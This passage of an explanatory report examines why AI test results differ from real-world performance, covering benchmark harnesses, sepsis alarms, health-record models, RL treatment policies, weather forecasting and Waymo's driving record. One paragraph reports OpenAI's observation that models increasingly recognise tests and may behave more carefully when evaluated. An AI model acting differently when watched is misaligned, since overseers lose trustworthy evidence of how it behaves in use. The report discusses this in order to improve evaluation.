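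A larger difference appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that tests how efficiently an agent learns to solve them. An EconoTimes article (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another set-up called a Provider Adapter. This 37-point gap is larger than many of the differences between competing models, yet published scores often appear without a description of the harness.

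The benchmark's scoring rule also matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test counts the actions an agent uses as well as whether it finishes. If the test measured only completion, an agent that finished every puzzle after a great deal of trial and error would get a perfect score. In a risky setting, those extra trials could be the most important part of the result.

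High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model's work is good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The index could still rank the models correctly, because a ranking can show which model is better without showing whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

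### Why results in use can be better or worse

Even an accurate test can give the wrong overall figure if its mix of cases differs from the mix in use. If condition c makes up a share w_c of cases and the system succeeds in a share s_c of them, then

overall success = Σ w_c · s_c

A benchmark's average score depends on how much weight each disturbance gets, and those weights may not match the conditions a robot meets in use. LIBERO-MOR weights its 22 disturbances equally, which puts TBD-VLA slightly ahead of CogACT, at 59.5% and 58.3%. If a robot's main problem is that its joint readings sometimes go missing, CogACT would be a much better choice despite its lower average. Based on the share of its success that each model kept under that disturbance, CogACT would succeed about 67% of the time and TBD-VLA about 36%.

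The mix of cases can also make a system look worse in tests than it is in use. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 20% of prompts that people write to provoke it and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A safety test of only provocative prompts would show a failure rate of 20%. If one prompt in a thousand is provocative in use, the rate there would be about 0.12%. The test is still useful, because provocative prompts may lead to the most serious harm, but it doesn't estimate how often users will see a failure.

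OpenAI identifies a related problem with its traditional safety evaluations, which developers usually design around particular kinds of bad behaviour and situations that have already caused trouble. The results may therefore be less informative about the full range of use. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and may behave differently when they do. If they are more careful, the results will be too favourable. OpenAI therefore also recommends examining real conversations, which its alignment blog describes as less vulnerable to this problem. However, these can reveal failures only after deployment, and they contain few examples of rare but serious events.

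A robot that succeeds in 96.75% of separate tasks would complete 20 in a row only about 52% of the time if failures are independent. If a few conditions cause most of the failures, users who often encounter those conditions will see far more failures than others. LIBERO-Plus runs each variant only once, so its results don't show whether a robot always fails in certain situations or fails unpredictably in all of them.

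Reporting an agent's best attempt overstates how reliably it performs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of independent attempts. At least one of two attempts will succeed 84% of the time, but both will succeed only 36% of the time. EBR-bench reports the better of two scored games, which is a reasonable measure of what an agent can achieve, but a user who needs every attempt to work should expect worse performance.

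### What a better test would report

Chen and colleagues recommend measuring success under normal and disturbed conditions with the same procedure and reporting both results, along with the share of normal success that remains under disturbance. On its own, that share can make a mediocre robot look robust, as it did with the driving policies described earlier.

They also recommend reporting results separately for each disturbance and level of severity. A buyer can then replace the benchmark's equal weights with estimates of how often each disturbance will occur in a particular factory or home. If nobody knows those frequencies, the buyer can still check whether the preferred model fails under any disturbance that seems likely.

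Ma and colleagues also assess the cost of training and running a model, and the quality of the evidence behind its score. Their system leaves missing measurements blank and doesn't calculate an overall score until they are filled in. This is less convenient than a single ranking, but it avoids treating an untested quality as either good or bad.

For language-model agents, the report should also specify the harness, the memory settings and the number of attempts. The average and worst scores across several attempts would be useful, as would separate scores before and after practice. For physical robots, the most informative addition would be trials in places not used in training, with the number of failures and what each one damaged.

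## What has happened in medicine, forecasting and driving?

Much of the field evidence comes from hospitals, because vendors sell the same model to hundreds of them and each hospital can check the model's predictions against its own patients.

### Sepsis alarms

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital software, released an alarm that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital's records. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from guessing. The alarm caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

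Changed conditions may explain only part of this gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when doctors intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by flagging cases that doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after doctors had acted. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, cite the same alarm as an example of a model whose performance declined over time, since its training data came from 2013 to 2015 and the test data from 2018 and 2019. Both explanations are plausible, and the validation did not distinguish between them.

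Results elsewhere were similar on average but varied a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. Performance does not always fall at new hospitals, though. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care, had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's own.

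Epic released a second version of the sepsis alarm in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alerts that were right | Threshold needed (0 to 100) |
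|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts would have been correct. The new version is clearly better, but a threshold that works at one hospital can work badly at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis was rarest there.

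Nobody can say how much transfer learning contributed, because all four systems fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, and no site ran it without fine-tuning. Epic had also replaced a logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees, and according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis.

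The table also overstates the alarm's performance in two ways. First, it leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Second, it counts an alert as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. To find one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts.

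The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts doctors to do these things could help create the cases it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

### Health-record models over the years

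Pretrained health-record models learn from the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. Guo and colleagues tested a design in which a network learns to predict the next day's codes from a patient's earlier ones. Developers then freeze the network and train only a last layer to predict a specific outcome, such as death in hospital.

In one study, researchers trained prediction models on Stanford patients admitted from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2021. They compared a pretrained model with a baseline, a logistic regression on counts of medical codes. For predicting long stays, the pretrained model's AUC fell by an average of 1.3% in later years, compared with 4.5% for the baseline. For admission to intensive care, the pretrained model's AUC had fallen by 3.3% by 2017–2021 and the baseline's by 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, however,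 the pretrained model's AUC fell by 7.3% and the baseline's by 4.4%.

The study's main result, an average performance loss of 3% for the pretrained model against 7% for the baseline, seems to cover only the two outcomes where the baseline had clearly declined. The study is still some of the best evidence that pretraining can slow a model's decline over time, because it includes a baseline without pretraining, which the earlier tests on dated hospital records lacked. The pretrained model also matched or beat a network of the same design trained from scratch on most measures, so the benefit does not come only from using a more powerful network. But the pretrained model's probabilities were sometimes less accurate than the baseline's, which matters if doctors act on the stated risk.

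Some changes come from record-keeping rather than patients. US hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked a model trained on records up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its accuracy declined gradually at first, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015. A hospital could anticipate a change like this and translate the codes in advance, but it would have no such warning of a gradual change in treatment.

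### Health-record models at new hospitals

Models that look equally good at home can differ widely elsewhere. *DeLLiriuM* predicts delirium in intensive care with a pretrained language model that reads the record as text. These are the AUCs (out of 100) of several models at the developers' own hospitals and on records from others:

| Model | Home hospitals | Outside hospitals | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
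| CatBoost (decision trees) | 84.1 | 77.2 | 6.9 |
| Plain neural network | 84.5 | 71.7 | 12.8 |
| ModernBERT (pretrained on text) | 82.2 | 71.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85.5 | 81.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 83.4 | 81.5 | 1.9 |
| DeLLiriuM | 84.8 | 82.5 | 2.3 |

The models' home scores differed by at most about three points, roughly as much as their uncertainty, so a hospital could hardly have used them to choose a model. Their outside scores differed by up to almost 11 points. The three models that held up best were all pretrained, but ModernBERT was also pretrained, and its score fell more than the decision trees' did.

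Studies that moved one hospital's pretrained model to another disagree. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, took a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to a children's hospital in Toronto and a general hospital in Boston. They compared it with decision trees trained on all the local data, averaging the AUC over eight predictions:

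| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model as it was | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after more pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the last row is reliably better than the first. The reduction in labelled data needed was more impressive. After the additional pretraining, the model needed only 128 labelled patients to match decision trees trained on every labelled patient. This fits the airflow experiments, where pretraining helped most when new data were scarce. The trees were still better at predicting long stays in both hospitals.

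Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, tested a similar transfer from Stanford to Columbia University's hospital in New York and got the opposite result. The Stanford model did consistently worse than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and also worse than ordinary models trained for each task. They tested only one transferred model, without further pretraining on local records, so the result may not apply to all such models. Differences in how the hospitals keep records may be part of the reason. Columbia logged an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year, and Stanford logged 29.

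Both studies trained the final layer on local patients, so even their "as it was" results show how well a model adapts with local labels. They provide little evidence of how a model trained elsewhere would perform if a hospital used it without retraining. *CardioMeta* (2026) did test direct transfer, from a population health survey to hospital records. Its predictions of diabetes, hypertension and heart disease became much worse, and limited fine-tuning on the new records recovered part of the loss.

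*Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (Nicora, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports the farthest transfer so far, from California to Italy. The team used the same Stanford model to predict how long patients would stay in a hospital in Pavia. They first had to translate the Italian codes, and found equivalents for 98% of diagnosis codes but only 36% of drug codes. Predictions from the pretrained features explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 68.5% for simple counts of codes. When the team trained on earlier years and tested on the period after 2020, these figures fell to 65% and 60.8%.

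The pretrained features stayed slightly ahead of simple counts overall and lost slightly less performance over time. But simple counts did slightly better in rehabilitation and oncology, and they also did better for patients with several admissions (67.9% against 61.8%). The second result is odd, because a model that uses a patient's history should gain most from a long one. The typical error was about three days with either method, which Nicora and colleagues consider too large for clinical use.

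Models can also perform well in new settings without pretraining. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that ordinary decision trees predicted deaths in intensive care with a median AUC of 0.817 across 115 outside hospitals. A more elaborate network scored 0.730, then reached 0.824 after its developers changed how it represented each clinical variable. How a model encodes a blood pressure or a lab result may matter as much as the amount of pretraining, and it is much easier to change.

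### Treatment policies learned from old records

RL suits sepsis treatment in principle, because doctors make a series of decisions about fluids and drugs and find out only later whether the patient survives. But an agent can't practise on patients, so researchers train it on records of what doctors did. They then have to use off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how patients would have fared under a policy the doctors didn't follow.

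The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would. If b(a | s) is the probability that doctors choose treatment a for a patient in state s, and π(a | s) is the new policy's probability, a patient's weight is the product over all decisions of

π(a | s) / b(a | s)

The estimated survival rate is then the weighted average over the recorded patients. If a patient received a treatment that the policy would never have given, the ratio at that step is zero and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate.

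*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that this can reward a terrible policy. Suppose a hospital has 900 mild cases, whom doctors leave untreated and of whom 882 survive, and 100 critical cases, whom doctors always treat and of whom 60 survive. The real survival rate is 94.2%. A policy of never treating anyone matches the doctors' decision in every mild case, so those patients get a weight of 1. It differs from their decision in every critical case, so those patients get a weight of zero and their 40 deaths are left out of the estimate. The estimated survival rate is therefore 882 out of 900, or 98%.

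A better formula would not fix this, because the records contain no untreated critical patients. The retrained warning model in the earlier example went wrong for the same reason, since its records showed only what happened after treatment. In practice, researchers also have to estimate b from the same records.

The longer a treatment lasts, the fewer patients have records that match a policy at every step. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* evaluated its sepsis policy on 1,500 patients from outside hospitals, with about 16 recorded steps each. If a fixed policy had an 80% chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match the whole record for only about 3% of patients, or about 42 people. An estimate based on so few patients can vary a lot by chance.

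That study estimated a survival rate of 95.83% for its policy, compared with 93.44% to 94.62% for four other algorithms. The estimates come from the records of patients whose doctors made their own decisions, and the researchers had selected patients with fewer missing values, so the figures are not comparable to a trial result. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* similarly estimated lower mortality than under the doctors' own decisions, but called for validation on patients from outside the study before any bedside test. These studies may have found better treatments, but they can't yet show that the treatments are better or that RL has saved any lives.

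### Floods on rivers without gauges

Most of the world's rivers have no gauge to supply training data, so flood forecasters need models that transfer from gauged rivers to ungauged ones. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained a single neural network on 5,680 gauged rivers. Its inputs were weather data and fixed facts about each river's catchment, such as terrain and soils, so it could learn how rain turns into flow on different kinds of land. They then tested it on gauges left out of training.

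The network's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from GloFAS, the leading global system. Its accuracy for floods of a size expected once in five years was similar to or better than GloFAS's accuracy for floods expected once a year. This is strong evidence that what a network learns from many rivers can carry over to a new one. It is weaker evidence about why the network outperformed GloFAS, because the two systems differ in their inputs and calibration as well as in how they learn.

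The network learned from all the rivers at once instead of being pretrained and then fine-tuned, so its training was closer to the varied levels that helped the CoinRun agents. In November 2024 Google, which runs the forecasts, said that a newer version of its model, trained on about three times as many gauges, was as accurate seven days ahead as its older version had been at five.

### Heat beyond the record

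Early evidence suggested that weather models trained on past data fail when the weather exceeds anything in that data. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with the best single forecast from the European weather centre's physics-based system. The AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record.

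Another explanation for that result doesn't involve extrapolation. Suppose tomorrow's high will be either 36°C or 42°C, with equal probability, and the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 39°C. It will therefore never forecast a record, even if it has correctly learned that the chance of one is 50%. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome instead of an average, so it will sometimes show 42°C.

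A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. It also tested the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. Google's WeatherNext 2 predicted the probability of record heat three days ahead 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble, by a score based on squared error. The other AI model was 21% better and the corrected ensemble 14% better.

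Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. The corrected ensemble did just as well on this measure, at 9% to 16%, but partly because it predicted too many records. Only about 72 records occurred for every 100 it forecast, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext 2.

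A "record" here is a temperature higher than any at the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so it may have seen some of the temperatures counted as records in the test. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records using data up to 2021, and also tested how far beyond the record the AI ensembles still outperformed the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles' advantage grew as heat exceeded the record by larger margins, but for wind it shrank with larger margins and at longer forecast ranges.

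Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. This overprediction accounts for part of the AI models' growing lead. The two studies used different thresholds and judged forecasts against different reconstructions of the actual weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues showed with older forecasts that changing only the reconstruction can reverse a ranking.

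Some of these systems used transfer learning. Google pretrained WeatherNext 2 on a long historical reconstruction of the weather, then fine-tuned it on the data used to start the European centre's operational forecasts. Another model, U-Cast, first learned to make single forecasts and was then briefly fine-tuned to produce ensembles. But no one has compared either model with a version that skipped a training stage, and WeatherNext 2 also had more recent training data than its AI rivals, so its lead can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

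### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

A local heat record is in one respect a mild test of extrapolation, because a temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model learns from both. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation directly by removing storms from the training data of an AI model called FourCastNet. For one version, they removed all hurricanes of Category 3 or above. For others, they removed such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific.

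All versions of the model forecast everyday weather about equally well. The one trained without strong storms from any ocean could not forecast Category 5 hurricanes accurately, a failure that average accuracy did not reveal. It had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The experiment is also a rare one that isolates transfer, because the versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently by using what they had learned from the other ocean.

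FourCastNet is an older model that makes single forecasts, so the result may not hold for newer ensembles. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, released for experimental use in June 2025, was trained on a global weather reconstruction and records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. In the company's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of the European centre's ensemble. These averages don't answer Sun and colleagues' question, because the model would have to be trained without the strongest storms to test that.

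### Driving

Developers of driverless cars combine pretraining, imitation, simulation and RL, and the clearest evidence about each comes from simulated tests. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. They compared imitation alone with imitation plus RL, using simple rewards for safe driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the human data covered thoroughly, but adding RL cut failures by more than 38% in the most dangerous ones. The robot arm that learned to recover from its own mistakes showed a similar pattern.

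RL can also work without any human examples. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple let simulated cars practise among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. The resulting policy beat earlier ones on three benchmarks, including recorded traffic with human drivers, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. The Go programs had also practised mainly against themselves, which is a reason for caution. The simulator gave the cars the positions of other road users directly, so the experiment did not test how well the policy would drive using cameras in fog.

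Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven on real roads without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

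These figures can't be credited to RL or pretraining, because no published comparison shows how crashes change when one part of Waymo's system is removed. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large pretrained model, smaller models that learn from it and run in the car, and training with rewards in simulation. The cars also have several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, separate safety checks and remote staff, and Waymo chooses where they operate.

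A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 left roughly 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it has understood the scene. With so many lights out at once, these requests piled up. Cars waited in the road for answers, some blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

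Waymo's cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but this time many more of them did so at once, and the weak point was the human backup, which Waymo had sized for occasional requests. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the queue of requests, but it also means relying more on the software's decisions at junctions where the cars previously requested human help.
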